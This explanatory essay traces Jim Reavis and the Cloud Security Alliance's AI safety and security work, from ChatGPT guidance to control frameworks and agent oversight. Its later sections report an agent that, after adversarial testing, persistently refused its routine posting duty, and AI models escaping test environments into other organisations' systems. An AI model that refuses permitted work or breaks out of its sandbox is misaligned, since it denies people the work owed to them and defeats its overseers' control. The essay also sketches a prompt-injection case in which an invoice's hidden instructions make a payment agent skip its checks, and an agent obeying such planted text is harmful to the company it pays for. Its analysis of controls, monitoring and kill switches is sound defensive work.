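# Jim Reavis on AI Safety and AI Security

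## Who Jim Reavis is and how the AI Safety Initiative got its name

Jim Reavis is the co-founder and chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an American non-profit that writes security guidance and runs certification schemes for cloud computing. CSA has also published guidance on artificial intelligence since 2023. In December of that year it launched its main AI programme, the AI Safety Initiative, with five large technology companies as partners. "AI safety" already had several meanings by then. Researchers who worry that very capable AI systems could escape human control use it for their field, while other people use it for problems like biased hiring software and self-driving car crashes. CSA specialises in security, which is mostly about stopping attackers, and its first AI publication was also about security. Reavis uses both "safety" and "security", often together, and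 adds "responsible".

In Techstrong.tv's *Jim Reavis CEO and Co-founder of Cloud Security Alliance*, Reavis recalled that he went to work for a bank after earning a degree in business and computer science at Western Washington University. He became the bank's IT manager, and in 1988 he began protecting its systems as part of that job. A start-up and years of consulting followed. He launched CSA in 2009, and in 2016 the Information Systems Security Association, a professional body, inducted him into its hall of fame, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's biography page, *Jim Reavis*.

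CSA grew out of the observation that when a company rents computing power in the cloud, it still owns its information but no longer holds the machines that store it. Reavis, looking back in Illumio's *Live from Black Hat 2025*, called this separation hugely significant. The customer needs a way to know whether the provider looks after those machines properly, so CSA published guidance, trained and certified professionals, assessed providers, and listed the results in a public registry called STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk). In a 2024 podcast, On Location With Sean Martin And Marco Ciappelli's *Celebrating 15 Years of Leadership in Cloud Security*, Reavis described the plan as research, local chapters around the world, education, and certification of people and organisations. He has applied it to AI with few changes.

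### Security, safety, alignment and responsible use

AI security means protecting AI systems and their data against people who would steal, alter, misuse or disable them. Security professionals usually break this down into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Huang (2024) applied the three to AI in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, an article on CSA's website. Confidentiality fails when a language model trained on sensitive records repeats some of them in an answer to a stranger. Integrity fails when someone tampers with the training data, so that the model gives erroneous or biased results. Availability fails when people need the system and it is down, for instance because an attacker has flooded a hospital's diagnostic service with requests.

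AI safety means preventing harm *from* AI systems, which can occur without an attacker. For example, a recruitment tool that has learned prejudices from old hiring data can do harm while working as built. Some people use the term only for faults in today's products, while others use it for everything up to human extinction.

AI alignment is the narrower problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is very capable. Many researchers treat it as the core of safety, but a system can do what its user intends and still cause harm, as when a chatbot helps a swindler write a convincing letter.

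Responsible use is more about the organisation than the AI system. It means using AI lawfully, ethically and accountably, whether or not anyone attacks the system. For example, a lender that uses a model to sort applicants has to be able to explain the result and take responsibility for it.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), a research paper with the same short title as Huang's article, describes a self-driving car that is safe in normal conditions but open to remote hacking, and a medical AI system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of bias. The paper also notes that misuse is harder to classify. If a criminal gets a chatbot to write malicious code, it is about equally reasonable to call that a security failure or a safety failure.

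### From a ChatGPT post to an initiative

Reavis published his first substantial post on ChatGPT, *Hi ChatGPT, please help Cybersecurity*, on 31 January 2023, two months after OpenAI released the chatbot. In it, Reavis (2023) proposed a white paper with four parts: how attackers could use the tool, how defenders could use it, how someone could attack the tool itself, and how a business could use it securely. The word "safety" does not appear in the post. The first part would count as safety under a broad definition, since it concerns harm that people do with AI, but Reavis treated it as a security problem, a new source of cyberattacks.

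CSA released the paper, *Security Implications of ChatGPT*, as a near-final draft on 24 April 2023. The four parts had survived with one change of wording: secure business use had become "guidelines for responsible usage". In the announcement by the Cloud Security Alliance (2023), Reavis defined CSA's role as leadership in "securing AI as a Service". He expected companies to take up AI much as they had taken up the cloud, and wanted CSA to extend its existing control frameworks and certificates to cover it. (A control, in auditing, is a specific safeguard that an organisation must have in place and that an assessor can check for.)

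By the Cloud Security Alliance's own count, the paper identified more than a dozen ways for an organisation to improve its cybersecurity with ChatGPT. It also described attack techniques, which Redmondmag's *AI Safety Initiative Formed by the Cloud Security Alliance* (2023) summarised as asking a chatbot which applications commonly run on a given platform, having it look for weaknesses in code, writing phishing e-mails, and producing malware that rewrites itself to avoid detection. The paper also covered prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model malicious instructions to make it misbehave. It had little on how an organisation should use generative AI securely, and promised a follow-up on that.

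On the day of the April release, Reavis also opposed an open letter that had asked AI laboratories to pause their work for at least six months. In a blog post quoted in *How CSA is Addressing AI and ChatGPT* (Theimer, 2023), he rejected a pause because someone would cheat to gain a competitive edge. He found generative AI impressive, though not "'Matrix' take-over-the-world impressive". He proposed instead to develop best practices for today's AI and let developers learn from them, writing that "maybe raising a good AI child will create a responsible AI adult."

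So by April he knew the argument about dangerous future AI and had answered it, though under a title about helping to "secure" AI.

The name "AI Safety Initiative" was public by 20 July 2023, when the Cloud Security Alliance (2023) announced that Caleb Sima, a veteran security executive, would chair the initiative. In the announcement, Reavis said that CSA and Sima would "create the prescription for securing AI", while Sima talked about safety. "In the cybersecurity industry, our priority is safety," Sima said, and he wanted to work out how AI fitted "our existing safety principles".

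### The launch of 12 December 2023

The formal launch came nearly five months later. The Cloud Security Alliance (2023) named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners. Experts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, took part as well, along with other governments and academics. CSA counted more than 1,500 expert participants, the most for any initiative in its 14 years. Four working groups had begun to meet:

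- AI Technology and Risk
- AI Governance and Compliance
- AI Controls
- AI Organizational Responsibilities

CSA promised "reliable guidelines for AI safety and security", starting with generative AI, and tools to help customers deploy AI in a "safe, ethical, and compliant manner". It didn't define safety or security. It also said that the safeguards for current systems should help prepare for "much more powerful AI systems". SecurityWeek's *New AI Safety Initiative Aims to Set Responsible Standards for Artificial Intelligence* reported that the launch material also promised a programme on "critical ethical issues and impact to society", which goes well beyond confidentiality, integrity and availability. But the immediate plan, according to the same report, was to write security best practices.

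The partners described their goals in different terms. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief security officer, spoke of "safe and responsible AI systems" and of more advanced AI to come. Phil Venables of Google Cloud spoke of industry standards and pointed to Google's Secure AI Framework. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, called security "the foundation of trustworthy, safe, and responsible AI." Jen Easterly, CISA's director, wanted AI systems to be both safe and secure. All three company representatives were security executives, and only Clinton spoke mainly of safety.

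The press release doesn't quote Reavis, but he spoke to reporters about the initiative. In Duo's *New Initiative Seeks to Bring Collaboration to AI Security*, he said CSA had wanted to work on AI for several years, but the combination of generative AI with cloud delivery was "where we got the fuel for this idea". CSA floated some proposals to industry partners, and some were interested. He expected governments to regulate AI more heavily than they had the cloud, and found the AI companies more open to it, partly because "the stakes are higher". He also hoped to have a framework of AI controls ready within a year, but it took longer. In July 2025 he told Techstrong.tv that the framework, now called the AI Controls Matrix, would come out later that month.

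All of this concerns delivery models, controls and regulation, which are the CSA's usual business. The trade press treated the project as security work. Duo put "AI Security" in its headline, SecurityWeek called the project a "new security initiative", and neither seems to have found the official name puzzling.

### Ken Huang's distinction

Three months after the launch, Ken Huang, who co-chaired two of the initiative's working groups, tried to clarify the difference between "AI safety" and "AI security" in an article dated 19 March 2024. Discussions within the initiative had convinced him that people needed the explanation. This is slight evidence that members had joined the AI Safety Initiative without a settled idea of what "safety" covered.

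For Huang, security deals with malicious attacks, unauthorised access and data breaches, while safety deals with unintended harm from an AI system's own behaviour or outputs. Safety includes alignment with human values, which he considered central, as well as reliability, transparency, fairness and privacy. His survey of the field ranges from wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings of existential risk and the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that converts everything, including what people need to live, into paperclips. He also thought that safety, unlike security, lacked well-established terms.

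Huang's distinction between AI safety and AI security is usable but imprecise. He includes privacy in both, first as part of confidentiality and later as a component of safety. Deliberate misuse of a working system fits neither of his main definitions, although he mentions misuse elsewhere in the article. For example, a criminal who has a chatbot write phishing e-mails has not attacked the chatbot, and the harm is intended. This kind of misuse was also the first item on Reavis's list in January 2023.

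Huang was more definite about CSA's plans. He said the initiative would begin with AI security in its coming publications and that its long-term objective was to cover both safety and security. He offered the definitions as his own perspective, and the article does not attribute them to Reavis. His statement about the plans deserves more weight because he was helping to run the work.

### Why "safety"?

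Reavis did not say why CSA chose "safety" over "security" in his January 2023 post, his launch interview, or four other conversations, though he had several good openings to do so. Early in 2024, in the interview *AI Leadership Insights AI Safety Initiative*, the journalist Mike Vizard remarked that everybody was talking about AI safety and asked what the thinking behind the initiative was. Reavis answered that its mission was to provide best practices, education, and certificates that let organisations show they are using AI "responsibly and also safely". In the On Location With Sean Martin And Marco Ciappelli podcast, the host asked about the name of CSA's conference, newly rebranded as an "AI Summit", and Reavis said that CSA had gone where people's interest was. In 2025 he told Techstrong.tv that the initiative had started "almost like a company within a company", and in his conversation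 with Illumio he talked about security throughout.

The origin of the name can only be inferred. CSA did not use it in its April 2023 announcement but did in July, so it probably settled on the name in between. The spring argument over a pause, which Reavis was following, could have suggested it. President Biden's executive order on AI came too late to do so, at the end of October, as did the secure-development guidelines from CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November, though both may have made the name look timely at the launch.

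Perhaps CSA wanted a word broad enough to cover ethics and social effects as well as attacks. Huang's account supports this, as does CSA's *AI Safety Initiative* page of April 2024, which repeats the launch promise about ethical issues. But all of this evidence is from after the name was chosen. In July 2023 CSA described Sima's task as guidance for "secure and responsible adoption of AI", which is only slightly broader than security.

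The partner companies might also have suggested the word "safety". It was a common term at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Reavis said CSA had tested its ideas with industry partners. But he did not say when, and CSA did not announce the partners until December. Two of the three company executives in the press release also talked more about security than safety.

It seems at least as likely that nobody at CSA felt they were choosing between two fields. The closest thing to a stated reason for the name is Sima's remark, in the July announcement, that safety is the cybersecurity industry's priority. In that usage, security is the means of giving customers safety. CSA advertised its May 2024 summit in the same terms, with a session topic on "how cybersecurity makes AI safe". Reavis also talked this way when he recalled the pause debate for Vizard's programme. He described it as a question of whether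 to stop AI and "figure out how to secure it", where most people in that debate would have said "make it safe". He was paraphrasing off the cuff, so his choice of verb is weak evidence, but he had used "secure" about AI all through 2023.

CSA has kept the name for part of its work. In March 2026 it launched a separate non-profit for AI security and safety, the CSAI Foundation, but it also maintains an AI Safety Working Group for the "safe, secure, and responsible adoption" of AI. The *AI Safety Working Group* page opens with a line from Matt Knight's 2023 statement about helping to ensure that AI systems "are built to be secure".

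## What Reavis includes under safety

Reavis gave the AI Safety Initiative two aims, using AI "responsibly" and using it "safely", but didn't explain how they differ. His early 2024 interview with Mike Vizard, who pushed him on the initiative's scope, is the best guide to the problems he wanted it to cover.

Vizard saw "a world of difference" between protecting a model from flaws in its underlying software and stopping someone from using it for a bad purpose. His example of a bad purpose was redlining, denying people loans or housing because of the neighbourhood they live in, which in the United States has mostly hurt Black families. He asked whether the initiative would have separate groups for the two problems. Reavis agreed that the problems were different, said that CSA had a few working groups and probably needed more, and treated both problems as part of the job.

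Reavis's remedy for redlining was transparency. He said people should be able to see how a system reached its answer, and that explainability would help them understand redlining and other analysis that leads to "nefarious results". Vizard had asked about a nefarious purpose, but Reavis's wording also covers lenders who redline without meaning to. A model trained on old loan decisions may learn that applicants from certain postcodes were usually refused, and continue to refuse them.

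Explainability only helps find the problem, though. A bank might understand exactly why its model rejects applicants from a neighbourhood and keep the model because it is profitable. Someone has to decide the result is unacceptable, and Reavis didn't say who, or by what standard.

Reavis came closer to that question when he talked about companies that buy AI from others. He had recently met Singapore's cybersecurity agency, which expected the country's businesses to use AI systems rather than build rivals to OpenAI or Google. He thought such companies mostly need familiar things: risk assessment, compliance, security, and rules about who may use which data. But he added a newer question, whether a business's use of a model is ethical and appropriate, and he thought it applied even if the model came from OpenAI or Anthropic. So a company can't pass all the responsibility back to the lab that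 trained the model.

Reavis also discussed privacy and copyright. It seemed to him that people were leaning towards making language models "pretty darn respectful" of traditional copyright, and he thought this was possible. He hoped that good governance of the most powerful models would let their developers block some criminal misuse and give defenders better access than attackers.

Every item on this long list is something an organisation could get wrong and have to answer for. Reavis's description of safety therefore centres on responsible use more than on the behaviour of AI models.

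### The argument for guardrails during adoption

Reavis didn't present his reasoning as a formal argument, but the interview and a post from the end of 2023 fit together as one:

1. AI will affect nearly everything.
2. It reaches most organisations as a cloud service, so AI laboratories, cloud companies, software vendors and users share responsibility for it.
3. People should build guardrails while they adopt AI, and not stop to build them during a pause.
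4. The right tools are therefore best practices, education and certification.

Reavis told Vizard that AI was "probably the biggest tech trend in history to date". Even if he is right, one body may not be able to write useful rules for all of it. AI can do different kinds of harm in lending, medicine and policing, and a security organisation may know little about any of them, while guidance general enough to cover all three might not help anyone very much.

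Reavis could reply that the overlap is large. He guessed that the governments and industry groups working on AI were "about 80, 90% talking about the same thing". Many products also use the same few models, so it makes sense to check those models once. This is a good answer for protecting the models but a weaker one for discrimination, because what counts as unfair depends a lot on whether the system is choosing borrowers, patients or suspects.

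In *2024*, a post of 29 December about CSA's plans for the coming year, Reavis (2023) wrote that AI was coming to the cloud and changing it, which created "the ultimate shared security responsibility scenario". He added that CSA was not chasing "the next shiny thing". In ordinary cloud computing, the provider secures the buildings and machines, while the customer secures its own data and user accounts. With AI, more parties share the responsibility. A laboratory trains the model, a cloud company runs it, a software vendor puts it into a product, and a customer feeds it data.

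Reavis had already given a practical reason to care about this in the Cloud Security Alliance's April 2023 announcement: a typical large company has to check a handful of cloud infrastructure providers but thousands of online software services, and the software services are the bigger problem.

The cloud model divides the work of securing a system between parties to a contract, but a rejected loan applicant has no contract with the laboratory or the software vendor. The cause of the rejection may lie in the training data, the vendor's settings or the bank's cut-off score, and each company can blame the others. A bank may also run a downloaded model on its own machines, in which case it has no outside provider to share responsibility with.

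Reavis had considered the case of a company with its own model, which he compared to a private cloud. He could say that confusion about who is responsible is a reason to write down each duty and assign it to somebody, which CSA later tried to do. That is reasonable, but the applicant still depends on other people to enforce those duties.

Reavis took his case against a pause from a podcast on which he heard Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. As Reavis paraphrased him, developers need to build guardrails "in the context of everyone adopting it" because people keep finding new uses and new problems. This argument has some merit. Security researchers, for example, learned a lot about prompt injection by trying it on working chatbots.

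Learning from use works best when early failures are small and people can repair the damage. A system is also harder to withdraw once a hospital or bank depends on it. Reavis had seen fewer prompt injection attacks than he expected, and wondered whether attackers were waiting for more people to become dependent on AI. If so, a first year with few attacks is weak evidence of safety. Altman also ran a company that a pause would have hurt, so he is not a neutral authority on the question, though he may still be right.

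Reavis's best reply is the one he made in April 2023, that a pause fails if someone cheats. He could add that "during adoption" needn't mean "after release", since a developer can secure each product before selling it while the rest of the world keeps adopting AI. For a single product, this would also reconcile his view with CSA's 2025 statement that "building first and securing later" won't work for AI. Some tension remains for society as a whole because, on Altman's account, somebody has to run into the new problems before anyone can write rules for them. The reply is weakest for a failure too large to recover from, a possibility Reavis took up in later writing.

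A company can use guidance to learn what to do, education to train people to do it, and a certificate to show customers that it has done it. Reavis expected a "fully baked certification program" within a year, and thought that both companies that provide AI and those that use it would need certificates.

A sceptic would say that certificates mostly show that a company follows procedures. It can follow all of them and still sell a harmful model, and a careless company needn't apply. CSA's own researchers made part of this point when they called for AI audits that go beyond regulatory compliance and prioritise resilience, transparency and ethical accountability, according to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Report Offers Framework for Trustworthy AI* (2024).

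Reavis has a good answer, based on experience, to the problem of careless companies. CSA started its STAR registry for cloud providers in 2011, and Reavis wrote that by the end of 2023 it was central to vendor management at many enterprises. If big customers insist on a certificate, vendors will get one. But customer pressure doesn't keep a harmful model with excellent documentation from being certified. That depends on what CSA requires and what its auditors check.

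### The AI Trustworthy Pledge

CSA began with a promise that companies could sign before the certificates were ready. On 11 June 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) introduced the AI Trustworthy Pledge, which has four parts:

- **Safety and compliance:** put user safety first and obey the law.
- **Transparency:** be open about the AI systems the organisation builds or uses.
- **Ethical accountability:** make AI fair, and be able to explain its results.
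- **Privacy:** protect personal data to the highest standards.

Reavis told Techstrong.tv a few weeks later that he had taken the idea from CISA's Secure by Design pledge. He liked that CISA had secured companies' commitment without auditing every detail. More than a hundred companies had signed CSA's version in under a month. Transparency mattered to him because AI systems often surprise even their inventors, so people need to be able to find out afterwards why a system did what it did.

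Companies that sign the pledge get a digital badge, so the pledge is weak evidence of how they behave. Reavis described it as "qualitative", with measurement to follow in STAR for AI.

It is better evidence of how CSA uses its words. "Trustworthy" is the broad term here, with four parts, and safety shares one of them with legal compliance. Redlining would now come under ethics. Security isn't one of the four parts, which is odd for a security organisation, although the announcement promised "cybersecurity and trustworthiness standards" for later in the year. Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* does include resilience against attacks in trustworthy AI, along with human oversight, fairness and privacy.

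CSA still uses "safety" broadly. Its *How Organizations Can Lead the Way in Trustworthy AI* presents the pledge as a step in the AI Safety Initiative, so "safety" names the whole programme as well as part of one promise within it. CSA also offers a "Trusted AI Safety Expert" certificate with Northeastern University, which covers governance, risk management, privacy and cloud security.

Reavis switched between the terms just as easily. The day after the pledge came out, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced that its AI Safety Initiative had won a CSO Award, a prize for security projects. Accepting the award, he said the initiative reflected CSA's "commitment to advancing the future of cybersecurity". The announcement lists seven core areas for the initiative, of which three are about attacks and defence and one mentions ethics.

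### The AI Controls Matrix

The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is CSA's catalogue of safeguards for organisations that build or use AI. The first version came out on 9 July 2025 with 243 controls, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025). The current version, 1.1, has 247 controls in 18 subject areas, or domains.

In *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, CSA analyst Bregkou (2026) explains that the matrix contains everything in CSA's older Cloud Controls Matrix, so that a company can extend its existing cloud security work to AI. Of the 18 domains, 17 come from the Cloud Controls Matrix, one of them under a new name. The only new domain is Model Security, which has 13 controls.

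CSA also tried to settle who is responsible for what by sorting organisations into five roles. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) lists these as model providers, cloud providers, application providers, AI customers, and the "orchestrated service providers" that work between models and applications. Each organisation picks the controls that fit its role, which puts Reavis's idea of shared responsibility into a form that an auditor can use.

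The table shows the range of controls with a few examples drawn from the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which sets out what auditors should check at companies that train AI models.

| Control | What the company must do | What auditors check, among other things | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean desk | Keep confidential data out of sight in empty workspaces | Screen locks, and a policy that covers training data and prompts | Ordinary security |
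| Data poisoning | Prevent and detect tampering with training data | Vetting of data sources, monitoring for anomalies, a response plan | AI security |
| Ethics committee | Have a committee review AI applications | Diverse members, clear roles, no conflicts of interest | Governance |
| Bias and fairness | Regularly evaluate models and data for bias | Measurement tools, fairness goals in training, published findings | Model behaviour |

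Ordinary security controls make up the largest share of the AI Controls Matrix. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists the titles of all 243 controls in an earlier version of the matrix. Encryption and key management has 21 of them, data centres have 15, and laptops and other devices have 14. Together these make up 50 controls, about a fifth of the total, and most would be the same at a company that had never used AI.

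Governance controls are harder to count because nearly every domain starts with a control about having a policy. The clearest group is seven consecutive controls on acceptable use, impact assessment, bias, an ethics committee, explainability (two controls) and human supervision. These match much of what Reavis described to Vizard.

Fewer controls, perhaps ten judging by their titles, deal with a model that does harm when nobody is attacking it. These include the one on bias. Even within Model Security, seven of the 13 controls are about attacks or tampering, three are about documentation, and only two, on continuous monitoring and model failure, are plainly about a model going wrong by itself.

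Some controls are also worded more broadly than they are audited. One requires a company to check a model's output for "unwanted behaviour", which could mean almost anything. Its audit steps concentrate on two known security problems: insecure output handling, where other software acts on a model's output without checking it, and excessive agency, where a model has more power to act than its task requires. The guidelines do tell auditors to look at alignment techniques and the prevention of harmful output, but under a control about sandboxing, which means running AI tools in isolation from critical systems.

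The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has gone further on redlining than Reavis did in his 2024 answer. It now tells auditors to look for statistical tests of fairness as well as explainability. These include demographic parity, which compares how often different groups get a favourable result, and equalized odds, which compares error rates between groups. CSA also tells auditors to check that the company has dealt with any disparities. But it sets no maximum gap for either test, and a model can pass one and fail the other, so the company still decides, within the law, how much inequality to accept.

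CSA's comparison with other frameworks also suggests that the matrix is mostly about security. Its analysts checked how far each framework covers the matrix's 247 controls. Bregkou reports that the German information-security agency's criteria for AI cloud services fully cover 85% of them, compared with 20% for the European Union's AI Act and 7% for the risk guidance from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology. She expected those gaps because the Act is about matters like transparency and human oversight and doesn't prescribe the security of data centres. Because the percentages measure coverage of the matrix's controls, they don't show how much of the Act is missing from the matrix.

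### How STAR for AI checks the controls

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched STAR for AI on 23 October 2025, somewhat later than Reavis had predicted to Vizard. It has two levels. At Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire, now 320 questions long, about how it meets the controls, and CSA publishes the result in its registry. Level 1 doesn't require an outside audit.

The company can also run its answers through an automated checker called Valid-AI-ted. Reavis described the tool to Techstrong.tv in July 2025, when CSA was using it only for cloud assessments. It is a language model with detailed guidance on auditing and implementing controls, and it might, for example, flag a company's account of how it manages encryption keys as inadequate. Reavis placed it somewhere between a self-assessment and an experienced auditor, and said that people should stay involved. The checker assesses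 what a company has written about its safeguards but doesn't test the company's AI.

Level 2 brings in outside auditors. When it opened on 20 November 2025, a company needed the questionnaire, a Valid-AI-ted score and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced that Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to qualify. According to the Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025), the early rules let a company answer "YES" for a control with minor gaps if it documented them and set a date for fixing them. That is sensible in a new scheme, but it means a "YES" did not always mean the safeguard was finished.

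CSA has since tightened the process by requiring the auditor, instead of the company, to submit a Level 2 certification, according to its *Submission Guide* (2026).

An auditor who follows CSA's guidelines will ask a model provider for its policies and also for evidence of bias assessments and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. This makes it harder for a company with a harmful model to get certified on good paperwork alone. But the auditor mainly reviews tests that the company has run or paid for, and judges them largely against the company's own policies. So a certificate is decent evidence that a company looked for problems, but weaker evidence that its model has none.

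Companies can now also reach Level 2 without ISO/IEC 42001. They can extend a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security, or use a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines a service company's controls. Every route uses the AICM, including its controls on ethics and bias. CSA titles its page for the programme *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* and promises there to show how AI systems address "security and governance expectations". That phrase describes the contents of the matrix more accurately than "safety" does.

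## Agents and catastrophic risk in Reavis's later writing

Few controls in the AI Controls Matrix deal with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. CSA began a project on that subject only in 2026. By then Reavis was writing mostly about AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools with limited human direction. He has mentioned catastrophic risk only briefly, usually while discussing a more practical subject.

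### What he has said about extreme risk

When Reavis rejected a pause in April 2023, he didn't think generative AI was about to take over the world. By early 2024 he had been talking to the "frontier model companies", which he defined for Mike Vizard as those that might reach artificial general intelligence fastest. In an answer about regulation, he said that many people at these companies understood that AI "could be very existential" and wanted governments to share responsibility for their decisions. He was describing other people's views and may have used "existential" loosely, and he didn't say that he expected AI to threaten human survival.

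Reavis told Vizard that AI might get much more powerful "a lot sooner than we think". He concluded that if the industry built guardrails now and kept revising them, it would have a strong governance structure for those more powerful systems. CSA's later work on extreme risk is based on that claim.

In July 2025 Reavis told Techstrong.tv that CSA still had to work out controls for "catastrophic things when it gets kinetic", meaning when AI moves physical machines such as robots. He admitted CSA had no solutions yet. He didn't say how big a catastrophe he had in mind, and a robot that kills a factory worker is a very different problem from one that endangers a country.

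Reavis made his strongest statement on 29 April 2026 in *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (Reavis, 2026), where he described a new project on AI risks that are "a real threat to humanity in the future". This time he was speaking for himself. But it is one phrase in a long post mostly about the agents that companies already use. A donor had also paid for the project, so it's hard to tell how much of the change came from his own thinking and how much from the grant.

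### From one model to many agents

Reavis (2026) had explained his interest in agents a month earlier, in a March post also called *Securing the Agentic Control Plane*. He argued that the question was "no longer just whether a model is safe or accurate", because ordinary software carries out instructions while agents act on their own initiative. People also need to know whether a whole "ecosystem of agents" will stay within defined boundaries over time. An agent that can open files, spend money and deal with other agents needs an identity, permissions and supervision, much as an employee does, but there may be thousands of agents and they work much faster.

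Reavis calls the systems that do this supervising the "agentic control plane." In computer networking, the control plane decides where traffic may go, while other equipment carries it. Reavis's version covers agents' identities and permissions, how they work together, what they do while running, and how far to trust them.

Reavis is right that testing a model in isolation leaves a lot out. A model that passes every test can still do damage if a company gives it the wrong permissions, and two agents that each behave well can cause trouble together. But the value of "defined boundaries" depends on the judgment of the people who define them. If a company allows its agent to send a million junk e-mails, the agent can do so without crossing a boundary.

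In April, Reavis attributed the urgency to "two exponentials", the growing abilities of AI models and the spread of agents through companies. Once one team shows that an agent can do a job, he wrote, neighbouring teams copy it, and security staff lose track of how many agents there are. He gave no measurements of either trend, so "exponential" is best read as "very fast". His point about the combination doesn't depend on the exact rate, though. An agent that can negotiate contracts is more useful than one that summarises documents, and it does more harm when it fails.

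CSA launched the CSAI Foundation because Reavis had decided that guidance was no longer enough and that CSA should run some of the necessary systems itself. For example, the foundation operates online communities where agents work alongside people, to watch how the agents behave. It had six programmes in April and listed seven by November, having added a centre for containing and recovering from failures involving agents.

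### An agent that pays invoices

Reavis reduced the control plane to three questions: how to tell which agent did something and who is accountable for it, how to keep agents within their permissions, and how to continuously measure whether they deserve trust.

Reavis (2026) supplied a good test case in *The hidden risk of AI autonomy*. He asked readers to imagine a massive payment to a vendor they don't recognise, authorised by the company's AI agent rather than by anyone in finance. The agent was working as designed, but "for an attacker who knew how to ask".

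Suppose a furniture maker has an agent like this, which reads invoices, compares them with purchase orders and pays them. For identity, the company gives the agent its own account and names a manager who answers for it. The payment log then lists the agent as the payer instead of just "finance". For permissions, the company lets the agent pay only approved suppliers, up to £5,000 at a time, and doesn't let it add a supplier or change anyone's bank details. For measurement, a separate program watches the payments and warns the manager about unusual ones, and the company tests the agent again whenever it changes the underlying model.

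The permissions would have stopped the payment in Reavis's story, because the vendor was unknown and the sum was large. Other failures are harder to catch:

| What goes wrong | Do the safeguards catch it? |
|---|---|
| A thief steals the agent's password and logs in from abroad | Identity checks should block the login |
| The agent starts paying some invoices twice | Permissions allow it, but monitoring should notice |
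| A dishonest approved supplier hides instructions in a £4,000 invoice, telling the agent to skip the purchase-order check | Permissions allow it, and monitoring may miss it because the sum looks normal |
| A purchasing agent orders wood that nobody needs, and the invoice agent pays for it | Each agent stays within its limits, so only a check across both would help |
| The company tells the agent to pay small suppliers late, to save cash | No, because the agent is following company policy |

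The dishonest supplier succeeds because identity and permission checks establish who is acting and what they may do, but not whether they have a good reason to do it. CSA has started to work on this. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), the foundation took over the Autonomous Action Runtime Management specification, for checking an agent's actions as they happen against their context, the company's policy, and the intent behind them. Such a check might hold back the £4,000 because no wood had arrived. But intent is difficult to establish, because the checking software has to infer it from instructions and records, and the supplier tampered with the instructions.

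Late payment is a different problem because the company sets the boundaries but someone else bears the harm. Rich Mogull, CSA's chief analyst, wrote about harm to outsiders in August 2026, after several AI models had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. In *Downwind of the Labs*, Mogull (2026) compared every organisation that runs agents to the owner of a small chemical plant, whose accidents can reach people who never agreed to the risk. He advised companies to isolate an agent as if it were an adversary, monitor it without relying on its own logs, and keep a kill switch that works without its cooperation. For the furniture maker, this means the bank's software should enforce the £5,000 limit, because anyone who can manipulate the agent can remove a limit that exists only in its instructions.

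### The agent that stopped posting

Continuous testing may have side effects. CSA adapted its method of certifying human professionals to AI agents, using repeated adversarial tests, a form of red-teaming. In his April post, Reavis reported that one of the agents then persistently refused to post to a community platform, which was its main duty and which it had done routinely for weeks. The agent said, unprompted, that the tests had pushed it into refusing its own work. Reavis called this "safety overfitting" and warned that the industry could end up with agents that are "safe" only because they refuse to do anything.

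In machine learning, overfitting means that a model has learned its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. Reavis didn't say whether CSA had trained the agent on the tests or the agent had only kept a record of them in its memory. In the second case, deleting the record might have fixed the problem.

This is a single anecdote, and CSA has not published a design for the experiment. It shows that an agent can go from routine work to refusal during a period of heavy testing, which is reason enough to check that an agent still does its job afterwards. But the tests may not have been the cause, since someone might have updated the model or changed the platform in the same weeks. The agent's explanation doesn't establish the cause either, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without knowing what caused it.

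A better experiment would take two groups of identical agents, put one group through the adversarial tests, then give both the same posting job and count the refusals in each group. It would also give some idea of how common the problem is.

Reavis's warning is sensible even if he has the cause wrong. A test that only counts harmful actions gives a perfect score to an agent that does nothing. If the furniture maker's agent refused every invoice, it would never pay a fraudster, but it wouldn't pay the honest suppliers either.

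### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

The project behind Reavis's phrase "real threat to humanity" is the Catastrophic Risk Annex, which CSA announced the same day, 29 April 2026. It will extend the AI Controls Matrix to cover loss of human oversight, uncontrolled AI systems, and other events with irreversible consequences for a whole society. Reavis credited only "a generous benefactor", but CSA named the funder as Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that supports long-term AI safety work.

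Reavis's plan starts with expert scoring by the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions separately and usually anonymously. An organiser then shows everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may revise their own answers over several rounds. If nine experts think a certain failure is unlikely and one thinks it is probable, that one can try to persuade the others by argument, and nobody has to defer to the most famous expert.

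Reavis didn't specify whether the experts would score how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be, or how much a given control would help. Ten experts can agree and still be wrong, since they may share a blind spot, and there is no settled method to check their scores against. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reviewed five research traditions, drew on a workshop of 22 experts, and produced an agenda of open questions. The Delphi scores will be informed opinions about what to work on first, which is useful as long as nobody mistakes them for measured probabilities.

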